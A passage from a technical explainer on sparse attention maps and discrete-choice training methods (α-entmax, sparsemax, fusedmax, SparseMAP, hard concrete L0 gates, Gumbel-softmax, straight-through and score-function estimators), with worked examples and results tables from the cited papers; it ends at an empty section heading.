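In the running example at α = 1.5, the derivatives of the four weights with respect to α are about 0.27, 0.02, −0.29 and 0. Raising α by 0.01 would move roughly 0.003 of the weight from the third item to the first. If that lowers the loss, gradient descent raises α and makes the head sparser.

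They compared this model with an ordinary transformer and with one that had α fixed at 1.5 everywhere:

| BLEU | German–English | Japanese–English | Romanian–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 29.79 | 21.57 | 32.70 | 26.02 |
| α = 1.5 | 29.83 | 22.13 | 33.10 | 25.89 |
| Learned α | 29.90 | 21.74 | 32.89 | 26.93 |

Most of these differences are small, and the paper gives one score per cell without a measure of spread. In the recurrent models above, the spread over three runs ranged from 0.06 to 0.37 points. The only difference that clearly stands out is the learned α's gain of 0.91 points on English to German, the largest dataset. The sparse models trained at 90 per cent of softmax's speed with a fixed α and 75 per cent with a learned α.

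The learned values of α varied a lot. Most of the heads that the paper tracks became denser at first, and after about a thousand steps some of them started to become sparser. In one head, α fell to about 1.3 and then climbed to nearly 2. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, the final values formed two clusters, one close to 2 and one between 1 and 1.5. In the decoder, which writes the translation, they formed a single cluster for each of its two kinds of attention.

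Correia and colleagues also measured density, the share of words that get a nonzero weight. With α fixed at 1.5, most heads were sparse and the three kinds of attention had similar densities. With learned α, many attention vectors were fully dense, and the authors suggest that "entirely sparse Transformers are suboptimal". They speculate that decoder heads were denser because the decoder can use only the words generated so far, and dropping some of them would lose too much information.

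Both sparse models also had more diverse heads than the softmax model. The measure of diversity was a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated as the entropy of the heads' average attention weights minus the average of the heads' own entropies. It is zero when all heads have identical weights, but sharpening alone can raise it. Two heads with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) score about 0.03 on a scale up to 1. If their weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score rises to 1, though each head still favours the same word. So the sparse models' higher scores may partly reflect their sparsity.

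One head in the learned-α model, with α = 1.91, joins pieces of words that the tokeniser split. The two best such heads scored 88.5 and 89.8 per cent on a measure of how much weight goes to the other pieces of the same word, while no softmax head passed 80. Another head links question words to the question mark. When the current word was a question word, it put 99.5 per cent of its weight on the question mark, compared with 98.5 per cent for the softmax model's equivalent. Its α was only 1.05, which is almost softmax, so a head can apparently have a clear job without having many zeros.

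### Scaling the scores

A cruder way to control sparsity is to multiply all the scores by a constant c before applying the map. In the running example, sparsemax gives all four items nonzero probability while c is below 0.28, three up to 0.56, two up to 2.5, and above that it gives the first item all the probability. In softmax, the same control is called temperature. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, write the constant as 1/γ, where γ multiplies the quadratic term in the objective, but they left γ at 1 in their experiments.

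Sparsegen, which Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) introduced in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, looks like a different idea. In its simplest form it minimises

‖p − z‖² − λ‖p‖², with λ below 1.

The second term rewards concentrated weights when λ is positive, because ‖p‖² is largest at a corner of the simplex. Collecting the terms in p shows that the result is sparsemax(z/(1 − λ)), so λ only rescales the scores. Setting λ = 0 gives sparsemax, λ close to 1 puts all the weight on the top item (barring ties), and a very negative λ gives nearly equal weights. In the example, λ = 0.5 doubles the scores and gives (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), while λ = −1 halves them and gives (0.583, 0.383, 0.033, 0).

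Laha and colleagues chose sparsegen's λ on validation data. On French-to-English translation, sparsegen reached 37.27 BLEU, compared with 36.73 for sparsemax and 36.63 for softmax with a tuned temperature. On English-to-French, it tied with sparsemax at 35.78, below plain softmax at 36.00.

In attention, a fixed constant gives only weak control over sparsity, because the network computes the scores from trained weights and can make them larger or smaller to compensate. Correia and colleagues point out that the network can offset α in the same way, so they measured density as well as α.

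### Segments and whole structures

A scaling constant or α changes how many words get nonzero weight, regardless of where they are in the sentence. Niculae and Blondel introduced fusedmax, which favours contiguous segments. It adds a second penalty to the quadratic penalty of sparsemax, λ times the sum of |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ|. This penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring weights, so runs of neighbouring words often get exactly equal weights.

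Computing fusedmax takes two exact steps. The first pulls neighbouring scores towards each other, and the second applies sparsemax to the result. On the running example with λ = 0.4, the first step turns the scores into (0.8, 0.8, 0.1, −0.1), and sparsemax returns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The default of λ = 0.1 is too weak to make any neighbouring scores equal, and the result is (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). The related oscarmax encourages equal weights for words anywhere in the sentence, but a later correction to the paper states that the two-step method only approximates it.

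Niculae and Blondel tried fusedmax on three tasks. On the 570,000-pair inference dataset, test accuracy was 82.41 per cent, against 82.39 for sparsemax and 81.66 for softmax. In translation, every method was within one BLEU point of the best across ten language pairs. Fusedmax did better at summarising news sentences, scoring 28.42 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap, against 27.69 for sparsemax and 27.16 for softmax. Niculae and Blondel also claim improved interpretability, but support this with plots of attention weights. A highlighted phrase is probably easier to read than scattered words, but the equal weights within it come partly from the penalty, so they are poor evidence that the words mattered equally.

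Some models must choose a whole structure, such as the parse tree of a sentence, which links each word to the word it depends on. A 20-word sentence has more than 10²⁴ possible trees, so sparsemax cannot list and sort their scores. *SparseMAP* (Niculae, Martins and colleagues, 2018) instead works with the links, called arcs. A tree's score is the sum of its arcs' scores, and any mixture of trees gives each arc a probability of appearing. SparseMAP finds the mixture with the highest expected score minus a quadratic penalty on those arc probabilities. The result is a weighted set of a few complete trees, which can show ambiguity that the single best tree would hide, whereas a softmax would give every possible tree some probability.

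The algorithm needs only a procedure that finds the highest-scoring structure, which it calls repeatedly. *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020) extended it to problems where finding that structure exactly is too hard, for instance because the structure must obey logical rules. According to *Towards Dynamic Computation Graphs via Sparse Latent Structure* (2018), SparseMAP selects at most as many trees as there are possible arcs. This limit is useful when a network has to process each selected tree, though it is still 400 for a 20-word sentence.

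### When the number itself must be fixed

None of these methods lets a user directly set the number of nonzero weights. In the running example, any λ from −0.8 up to 0.6 leaves two nonzero weights, but a different set of scores would need a different range. If a thousand items have equal scores, α-entmax gives each a weight of 0.001 whatever the value of α.

Top-k guarantees the maximum number of nonzero weights. It keeps the k highest scores, sets the other weights to zero and usually applies softmax to the remaining scores. With k = 2, the weights in the example become (0.599, 0.401, 0, 0). However, the weights can change abruptly when the ranking changes. If the third score rises from 0.1 to just above the second score of 0.8, its weight jumps from 0 to about 0.401 and the second item's weight drops to 0. With sparsemax, both weights would be about 0.2 at that point. Top-k also keeps k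 items when only one is relevant, and drops relevant items when there are more than k.

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, compare α-entmax and top-k in terms of distance. If all queries and keys have length 1, a higher score means a key closer to the query. α-entmax with α above 1 then keeps every key within a radius that depends on the scores, while top-k widens the radius until it holds k keys. They tested the methods in small models, all under a billion parameters, that had to infer the rules of an artificial language from example strings. After training on 40,000 examples, accuracy was 95.5 per cent with α = 1.5 and 95.4 with either sparsemax or softmax. Keeping the top 16 keys with softmax weights gave 95.0, and keeping the top 16 with equal weights gave 86.4. Santos and colleagues attribute the last result to rigid sparsity,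 but the other top-16 model was just as rigid and lost little accuracy, so the equal weights look like the cause.

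## How does a hard concrete gate learn what to switch off?

Sparsemax and α-entmax divide a fixed total among competing items. This suits attention, but not choosing which weights a network should keep, since any number of them may be worth keeping. Louizos and colleagues give each weight its own random gate, so the number kept isn't fixed in advance. Training adjusts how likely each gate is to be nonzero, and afterwards a fixed rule permanently sets the gates that were mostly closed to zero.

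### The term that blocks the gradient

Each weight θⱼ becomes a product θ̃ⱼzⱼ, where θ̃ⱼ is an ordinary trainable number and zⱼ is the gate. In the simplest version the gate is a coin flip (a Bernoulli variable) that equals 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of nonzero weights is then π₁ + ... + πₙ, and training minimises

E[data loss with weights θ̃ⱼzⱼ] + λ(π₁ + ... + πₙ),

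where E is the average over all the coin flips.

This is easy to solve for a single weight. With the earlier data loss ½(θ − 3)², λ = 1 and θ̃ = 3, the loss is 0 when the gate is open and 4.5 when it is closed. The objective is therefore 4.5(1 − π) + π = 4.5 − 3.5π, and gradient descent raises π to 1. With the data loss ½(θ − 0.5)² and θ̃ = 0.5, the objective is 0.125 + 0.875π, and π falls to 0. The plain L0 penalty gave the same two answers.

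In a real network, the penalty is still easy to differentiate, because its derivative with respect to each πⱼ is λ. The expected data loss is hard to differentiate. Computing it exactly means running the network once for every pattern of open and closed gates, and a sampled pattern can't be differentiated with respect to the πⱼ. Louizos and colleagues considered three existing ways around this. REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient from the sampled losses alone, is very noisy. The straight-through estimator is biased, and the concrete distribution never outputs an exact zero.

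(The objective also has a Bayesian reading. Louizos and colleagues show that it approximates a standard method of inference under a "spike and slab" prior, which assumes that each weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a continuous distribution. λ is then the information cost of each weight that stays.)

### Building the gate

The solution is to draw a continuous random number and clip it. First draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute log u − log(1 − u), which follows the logistic distribution. Add a trainable number log α, called the location, divide by a temperature β, and apply the sigmoid:

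s = Sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β).

This is the binary concrete variable. The noise plus log α is positive with probability Sigmoid(log α), which training can adjust by changing log α. A low temperature pushes s close to 1 when the sum is positive and close to 0 when it is negative. The tutorial *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) derives the same formula from the two-class case of Gumbel-softmax, using the fact that the difference between two Gumbel variables is logistic.

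A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so two more steps follow. The first stretches s from the interval (0, 1) to a slightly wider interval (γ, ζ), with γ below 0 and ζ above 1. The second clips whatever sticks out:

s̄ = s(ζ − γ) + γ and z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, and most later work copies these values. With log α = 0, five draws of u give:

| u | Logistic noise | Binary concrete s | After stretching | Gate z |
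|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.781 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

A continuous random variable has no chance of hitting any one value exactly, but it has a positive chance of landing in an interval. Here stretching moves every s up to 1/12 to zero or below, and clipping then maps all of these values to 0. Similarly, every s of 11/12 or more ends up at 1. The hard concrete variable therefore has point masses at 0 and 1 and a continuous spread between them.

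### The penalty in closed form

The L0 penalty needs the probability that a gate is nonzero. The gate is nonzero when s̄ is above 0, which means that s is above −γ/(ζ − γ). Undoing the sigmoid on both sides turns this into

(log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β > log(−γ/ζ),

so the logistic noise must exceed β log(−γ/ζ) − log α. Logistic noise exceeds a number c with probability Sigmoid(−c), which gives

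P(z ≠ 0) = Sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

(Botteghi and Fasel's version omits the minus sign before γ, which would require the logarithm of a negative number.) The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. It is a smooth function of log α and needs no sampling, so only the data loss has to be estimated from random draws.

With the usual constants, β log(−γ/ζ) is about −1.60, so the formula becomes Sigmoid(log α + 1.60). At log α = 0, the gate is nonzero with probability 0.83 and exactly 0 with probability 0.17. By symmetry, it is also exactly 1 with probability 0.17, so about a third of draws are exactly 0 or 1.

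### Why the noise matters

Suppose log α has fallen to −3. Without noise, s would be about 0.011, the stretched value would be −0.087, and the gate would be 0. A small change in log α would leave the gate at 0, so the data loss would give no gradient. A gate that had closed by mistake would therefore stay closed. Sparsemax has the same problem with items outside its support.

With noise, the gate at log α = −3 is still nonzero in about 20 per cent of draws. Nearly all of these lie strictly between 0 and 1, where the clip has no effect and the gradient reaches log α. If using the weight lowers the loss in those draws, gradient descent raises log α. The gate's average value over the noise rises smoothly with log α, from 0.06 at −3 to 0.14 at −2, 0.29 at −1 and 0.5 at 0. But a closed gate has fewer chances to reopen as log α falls further, and at −6 it is nonzero in only about 1 draw in 80.

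*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) introduced a similar gate with Gaussian noise and compared it with a noiseless one in a linear regression where only 10 of 64 inputs mattered. With 60 training examples, a noiseless gate on a relevant input closed early and never reopened, while the noisy version closed but reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data. Over many simulations, the noisy gates also found the right inputs with fewer examples.

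Noise can also hurt performance, because the network changes randomly at each training step. *L0onie* (2022), which prunes small networks that each encode an image, reports worse performance with sampled gates, so it fixes each gate at its median during training. Louizos and colleagues drew only one set of gates per minibatch (the group of examples used in each training step). This makes the gradient noisier, but it lets the whole minibatch skip the same closed parts.

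### From a random gate to a fixed one

A finished model should not give random answers, so each gate needs a fixed value. Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and the temperature and use

ẑ = min(1, max(0, Sigmoid(log α)(ζ − γ) + γ)).

This reaches zero at log α = −2.40. During training, a gate with that location was still nonzero in 31 per cent of draws and averaged 0.10, so the rule deletes weights that the network was still sometimes using.

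Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, point out that this value is neither the mean nor the median of the gate. They use the median, which has the same formula with log α/β in place of log α. The median is zero when the gate is zero in at least half of draws, so the cut moves to log α = −1.60. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, who put gates on the components of language models, cut at the same place but set every surviving gate to 1:

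| log α | Nonzero in training | Average in training | 2018 rule | Median | Keep or drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20% | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.40 | 31% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 40% | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

For log α between −2.40 and −1.60, the 2018 rule keeps a gate that the other two rules drop. The gate's value there is at most about 0.10, so keeping it may have little effect on the output, but it would change the count of surviving parts. The keep-or-drop rule makes a bigger change just above the cut. It raises a gate at log α = −1 from an average of 0.29 in training to 1, which more than triples that part's contribution.

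The choice of rule matters little if training drives the gates far from the cuts. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw no significant difference between the median and the 2018 rule in preliminary tests. In their small networks for recognising handwritten digits, the gate medians started around 0.8 and had gathered near 0 and 1 by the fiftieth pass through the data. But training is not guaranteed to separate the gates this way. If every gate in a layer sits at log α = −0.75, the expected share of nonzero gates is 70 per cent, yet all three rules keep every gate.

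### Group gates and the 2018 experiments

Individual zeros scattered through a matrix rarely save computing time, because hardware multiplies whole blocks of numbers. Louizos and colleagues therefore let a group of weights share one gate, such as all the weights leaving one neuron. The penalty for a group is λ times the number of weights in it times the probability that its gate is nonzero, so closing a larger group's gate reduces the penalty more.

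Their first test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. One network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, with a gate on every input and every hidden neuron. An input's gate controls 300 weights, while a gate in the last hidden layer controls only 10, one for each digit. With the same λ everywhere, training kept 219 of the inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, as one would expect from those costs. With a separate λ for each layer, it removed neurons from the last layer as well. The weight counts below come from multiplying out the layer sizes:

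| Method | Units kept | Weights left of 266,200 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete, one λ | 219-214-100 | 69,266 | 1.4% |
| Hard concrete, λ per layer | 266-88-33 | 26,642 | 1.8% |
| Sparse variational dropout | 512-114-72 | 67,296 | 1.8% |
| Bayesian compression, version 1 | 278-98-13 | 28,648 | 1.8% |
| Bayesian compression, version 2 | 311-86-14 | 28,090 | 1.8% |

Hard concrete gates did at least as well as the older methods here, but the differences were small. Gallego-Posada and colleagues later trained gated networks of about the same size as the one with 1.4 per cent error, in five runs. Their validation error was 1.36 per cent at its best and averaged 1.77 per cent at the end of training. On a small convolutional network, the 2018 gates reached errors of 0.9 and 1.0 per cent, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 per cent for the alternatives.

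The larger test used a wide residual network, an image classifier with 36.5 million weights. This network is usually regularised with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With the better of two values of λ, the gates gave test errors of 3.83 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 18.75 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.89 and 18.85 per cent for dropout. The difference on CIFAR-10 is six of the 10,000 test images. Louizos and colleagues also calculated that the expected number of operations fell steadily during training, but this is a potential saving, and they did not report measured running times.

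These larger networks probably did not end up sparse. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the 2018 settings, the gates hardly moved from their starting values, and none of the medians they examined reached zero. The 2018 rule removes a gate only at an even lower value, so it would not have removed those gates either. Raising the gates' learning rate from 0.1 to 6 made them separate, and the network became sparse without losing accuracy. If the original runs behaved like the repeat, their small gain over dropout came from the noise in the gates and had little to do with removing anything.

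### Aiming at a chosen density

The coefficient λ sets how strongly the penalty discourages nonzero weights, but a user usually wants to choose how many weights remain. That number can respond very unevenly to λ. In an 18-layer image classifier that Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained, the density (the expected share of nonzero gates) stayed above 80 per cent while λ grew by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly dropped below 40 per cent. The shape of the penalty may contribute to this. Its slope with respect to log α is λp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the gate is nonzero, so it pushes weakly on gates that are almost always open and hardest on those at p = ½. Even on a small digit classifier, searching for a λ that gives a density within one percentage point of 50 per cent took at least six complete training runs.

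They instead set a target density ε and let λ change during training. After each step,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(density − ε)),

where η is a small learning rate. In this scheme λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It starts at zero, so the network first concentrates on the task. With a target of 0.5, a density of 0.9 and η = 0.001, λ grows by 0.0004 per step, and it continues to grow until the penalty is strong enough to close gates.

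Plain updates to λ overshoot the target, because λ is largest just as the density reaches it and takes time to fall. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset λ to zero whenever the target is met. The density may then rise slightly, which makes λ grow again. With targets of 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent, a 50-layer image classifier reached densities of 90.4, 70.8, 50.2 and 30.3 per cent, each in a single run.

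They also had to stop weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, from closing too many gates. Louizos and colleagues multiply each squared weight in this penalty by the probability that its gate is nonzero, so training can lower the penalty by closing gates. In one layer with a target density of 70 per cent, about 60 per cent of gates closed instead of 30. Blocking the gradient from weight decay to the gates brought the density close to the target.

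A target for the share of open gates does not directly set the share of weights kept, because a weight survives only if the gates at both its ends are open. If 80 per cent of one layer's gates and 70 per cent of the next layer's are open, only 56 per cent of the weights between them survive. The 50-layer network with a density of 50.2 per cent kept 42.5 per cent of its weights. The expected density can also differ from the density after the gates are fixed. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in place of fixed penalties throughout deep learning, measures density on the fixed gates in its own version of the λ search.

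Later work keeps the idea and changes the updates:

- *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) borrows an update rule from control engineering, which responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, and tests it on targets of 30 to 90 per cent zeros.
- *Federated Learning With L0 Constraint Via Probabilistic Gates For Sparsity* (2025) applies a density constraint to models trained on data that stays with separate owners.
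- *ConSA* (2026), which controls the sparsity of attention in language models, adds a penalty on the squared distance from the target. It also computes the sparsity from the gates' expected values, because sampled gates made the gradient too noisy.

*ConSA* justifies using expected values by arguing that they settle at 0 or 1 during training. The gates that barely moved in the CIFAR-10 repeat show that this depends on the training settings.

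### Two relatives with different noise

The recipe of stretching and clipping works with other kinds of noise, as long as there is a formula for the probability of landing at or below zero. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, use the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two trainable shape parameters, a and b. A uniform draw u gives

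k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a),

which they stretch to (−0.1, 1.1) and clip as before. They call the result HardKuma. The probability that k is at most x is 1 − (1 − xᵃ)ᵇ, and putting x = 1/12 into this formula gives the probability of an exact zero. With a = b = 0.5, the gate is 0 in 16 per cent of draws and 1 in 21 per cent.

The second parameter of a HardKuma gate lets the chances of an exact 0 and an exact 1 vary separately. In a hard concrete gate with β fixed, one determines the other, so a gate with a 14 per cent chance of being 0 has a 20 per cent chance of being 1. A HardKuma gate with a = b = 0.1 also has a 14 per cent chance of being 0, but a 62 per cent chance of being 1, so it takes intermediate values much less often. Bastings and colleagues put these gates on the words of a text, with a network that computes a and b for each word, and use a Lagrange multiplier to set the share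 of words selected. At test time, they set a gate to 0 or 1 if that is the most likely outcome. If an intermediate value is more likely, they use the mean of the unstretched variable.

The gate in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* is simpler still:

z = min(1, max(0, μ + ε)),

where μ is trainable and ε is Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. The probability that the gate is nonzero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5, the starting value, and σ = 0.5, it is 0.84, almost the same as for a hard concrete gate at log α = 0. The fixed gate is μ clipped to [0, 1], which is also the median. It reaches zero at μ = 0, where the gate was nonzero in exactly half of draws, so the 2018 rule's disagreement with the median does not arise. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting survival times, uses these gates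 to choose its input features.

Researchers disagree about which noise is better. Louizos and colleagues argue that clipped Gaussians imitate a coin flip poorly, because a Gaussian has a single peak and cannot concentrate near both 0 and 1. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* counters that logistic noise has heavier tails, which make the gradients noisier and the selected features less stable. In its test, networks told handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, with 20 random starts for each kind of gate. The variance of the number of selected pixels was 3.8 with hard concrete gates and 1 with Gaussian gates, and the Gaussian gates also picked more consistent pixels. Accuracy was similar, at 91.7 and 92.4 per cent. The comparison comes from proponents of the Gaussian gate, and it does not isolate the effect of the tails, since the two gates also differ in how they spread their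 values between 0 and 1. Instability hardly matters for compression, where any pattern with enough zeros will do, but it is a serious problem for a biologist who wants to know which genes predict a disease and gets a different list from each run.

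## How do these methods differ from Gumbel-softmax and straight-through training?

Where sparsemax and hard concrete gates soften a hard choice, other methods keep it as the goal and look for another way to get a gradient. They start from a discrete objective. If a model picks option k with probability pₖ and then has a loss of Lₖ, its expected loss is

p₁L₁ + ... + pₙLₙ.

Minimising this is easy when it is practical to compute all n losses. With thousands of options, or 2ⁿ patterns of open and closed gates, training usually has to estimate the gradient from a few random samples. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average, and its variance measures how much its estimates change from one sample to the next. The methods below mostly trade bias against variance.

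### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick turns a random pick into an argmax, the operation that returns the highest-scoring item. For each item i, we draw uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and add the Gumbel noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to the score zᵢ. We then pick the item with the highest total. The probability of picking item i is exactly softmaxᵢ(z).

This holds because exp(−(zᵢ + gᵢ)) can be treated as a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(zᵢ). The option with the highest zᵢ + gᵢ has the shortest wait. The probability that any one wait is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

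In the running example, the draws u = (0.441, 0.692, 0.259, 0.545) give noise of about (0.2, 1.0, −0.3, 0.5). The totals are (1.4, 1.8, −0.2, 0), so the second item has the largest total. Over many draws, the first item has the largest total 46 per cent of the time and the second 31 per cent.

The randomness now comes from a source without parameters, as the reparameterisation trick requires, but the argmax, like any hard choice, still blocks the gradient.

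### Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and *The Concrete Distribution* independently proposed the same solution, which is to replace the argmax with a softmax at temperature τ:

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / (exp((z₁ + g₁)/τ) + ... + exp((zₙ + gₙ)/τ)).

The same noise gives these samples at two temperatures:

| Temperature | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
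|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.507 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000015 |

No entry is zero at either temperature, for the same reason as with ordinary softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, single precision would round the last two entries down to zero, but *The Concrete Distribution* treats this as a numerical fault and avoids it by working with logarithms. The temperature does not affect which item has the largest entry, and that item is i with probability softmaxᵢ(z).

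With two items, Gumbel-softmax is the binary concrete variable, which hard concrete gates stretch and clip.

Lowering the temperature brings the samples closer to a hard choice but also makes the gradient noisier. For two items with equal scores, the derivative of the first weight with respect to its own score has a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.07 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.59. Most draws at the lower temperature have a clear winner and a derivative close to zero, but an occasional near-tie gives a derivative of up to 2.5.

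Jang and colleagues therefore recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, though a fixed temperature of 1 was enough on one of their two benchmark tasks. *The Concrete Distribution* kept its temperatures fixed and suggests starting the search for a good temperature around 2/3, the value that Louizos and colleagues later used for their gates. Lowering the temperature is still common. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train one network to choose the words or image patches that a second network may use, and lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training.

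### Why a relaxed choice can mislead

A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a gate is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (gate − 0.4)². The loss is 0.16 when the gate is closed and 0.36 when it is open, so the best p is 0. But if the gate could take values in between, a value of 0.4 would give zero loss.

Gumbel-softmax samples take values between 0 and 1, and many land near 0.4. At a temperature of 1, training settles at p ≈ 0.27. If a hard gate then replaces the relaxed one, the expected loss is about 0.21, which is worse than always keeping the gate closed. At temperatures below 0.2, the average gradient pushes p towards 0 from every starting point, so lowering the temperature fixes the problem here but adds noise.

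*The Concrete Distribution* describes this as a gradient that is biased for the discrete objective but unbiased for the relaxed one. It calls the loss of performance after the switch to hard choices an "integrality gap". A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, but a vector of four proportions can carry far more, and the rest of the network may come to depend on the extra information. The paper proves that the distribution over n options has no peak inside the simplex at temperatures of 1/(n − 1) or lower. This bound is 1/3 for four options and 1/7 for eight, but the best temperatures in the paper's tests were 1 and 2/3 respectively, so the bound is only a cautious starting point.

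### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the derivative of something smoother in the backward pass. With Gumbel-softmax, the usual construction is

output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft),

where stopgrad is an instruction to treat its argument as a constant when computing derivatives. The value of the output is the hard choice, because the two soft terms cancel, but its derivative is that of the soft sample.

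Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Their version handled coin flips, passing the gradient back as if the flip were the identity function. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some researchers use the name for this crude replacement and others for an estimator derived from a probabilistic model of the flip.

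In the running example, the forward pass outputs (0, 1, 0, 0), so the zeros are exact. With the upstream gradient (1, 0, 2, 0) and a temperature of 1, the gradient on the scores is about (0.178, −0.242, 0.105, −0.040). Every score gets a gradient, even though three of the weights are zero. With sparsemax, the third and fourth scores got none.

The estimator is biased, though, and in the coin-flip version changing a temperature is not enough to lower the bias. In the gate example, the derivative of the loss is −0.8 when the gate is closed and 1.2 when it is open, so the average is 2p − 0.8. This is negative for any p below 0.4, so gradient descent raises p there when it should lower it. Training settles at p = 0.4 with an expected loss of 0.24. Bengio and colleagues write that the estimator has the right sign when there is a single layer of neurons, but this gate is a counterexample. The claim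 holds when the loss is linear in the gate, because the slope then equals the difference between the losses with the gate open and closed.

It is also unclear what straight-through training minimises. *The Concrete Distribution* notes that nobody had shown straight-through estimators to be the gradient of any loss function, whereas Gumbel-softmax follows the gradient of its relaxed loss.

Straight-through training often works anyway. In a small experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with a gate on each of 2,000 hidden units, and constrained each gate to be open about 10 per cent of the time. Straight-through gates gave a test error of 1.39 per cent, compared with 1.60 to 1.96 per cent for the alternatives, and were among the simplest to implement.

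Two recent applications show why researchers accept the bias:

- *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) simulates systems in which one reaction happens at a time. A blend of reactions would no longer be an exact simulation, so the forward pass has to pick one. The paper reports that the biased gradients were effective in its applications.
- Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, look for a few tiles of a microscope slide that are enough to reproduce a classifier's prediction. They built one selector with Gumbel-softmax gates and another that keeps exactly K tiles and trains straight-through. The second removes a mismatch between training, where soft gates keep a little of every tile, and evaluation, which reveals whole tiles one by one.

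### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, multiplies the loss L of a sampled choice by the derivative of that choice's log-probability, so it doesn't need the derivative of the loss. Statisticians call the derivative of a log-probability the score function, which is unrelated to the scores z. For a coin flip h that is 1 with probability p = Sigmoid(a) and 0 otherwise, the estimate of the gradient with respect to a is (h − p)L.

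With p = 0.5 in the gate example, an open gate gives 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 and a closed one gives −0.5 × 0.16 = −0.08. The average is 0.05, which is the correct value. But half of the draws have the wrong sign, and the standard deviation is 0.13, more than twice the correct value.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can reduce its variance. With a baseline of 0.26, both outcomes give exactly 0.05, so there is no noise. This works only because there is one gate. With many gates, the loss also depends on the other gates, so no constant removes the noise from every estimate. Jang and colleagues note that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sampled vector.

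Unbiased estimators with better baselines are more competitive. *MuProp* (2015) introduced one that uses a linear approximation of the loss as its baseline, and reported that it significantly outperformed straight-through training on certain tasks. Jang and colleagues compared several estimators on two tasks with images of handwritten digits. In the first, a network predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top half, and in the second it learned to generate digits. The random units were either coin flips or ten-way choices, and all networks made hard choices when tested. Lower numbers are better:

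| Task and type of unit | REINFORCE | MuProp | Straight-through | Gumbel-softmax | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing digits, coin flips | 72.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Completing digits, ten-way | 73.1 | 63.0 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Generating digits, coin flips | 112.2 | 109.7 | 116.0 | 105.0 | 111.5 |
| Generating digits, ten-way | 110.6 | 107.0 | 110.9 | 101.5 | 107.8 |

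Gumbel-softmax was best in every row, but this ranking does not hold in general. *The Concrete Distribution* compared it with two other estimators, NVIL and VIMCO, which are unbiased, on similar tasks. For generating images, the unbiased estimators generally did better with linear layers and the relaxation with non-linear ones. All these networks were small, and the better choice seems to depend on the model.

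### Summing over a small support

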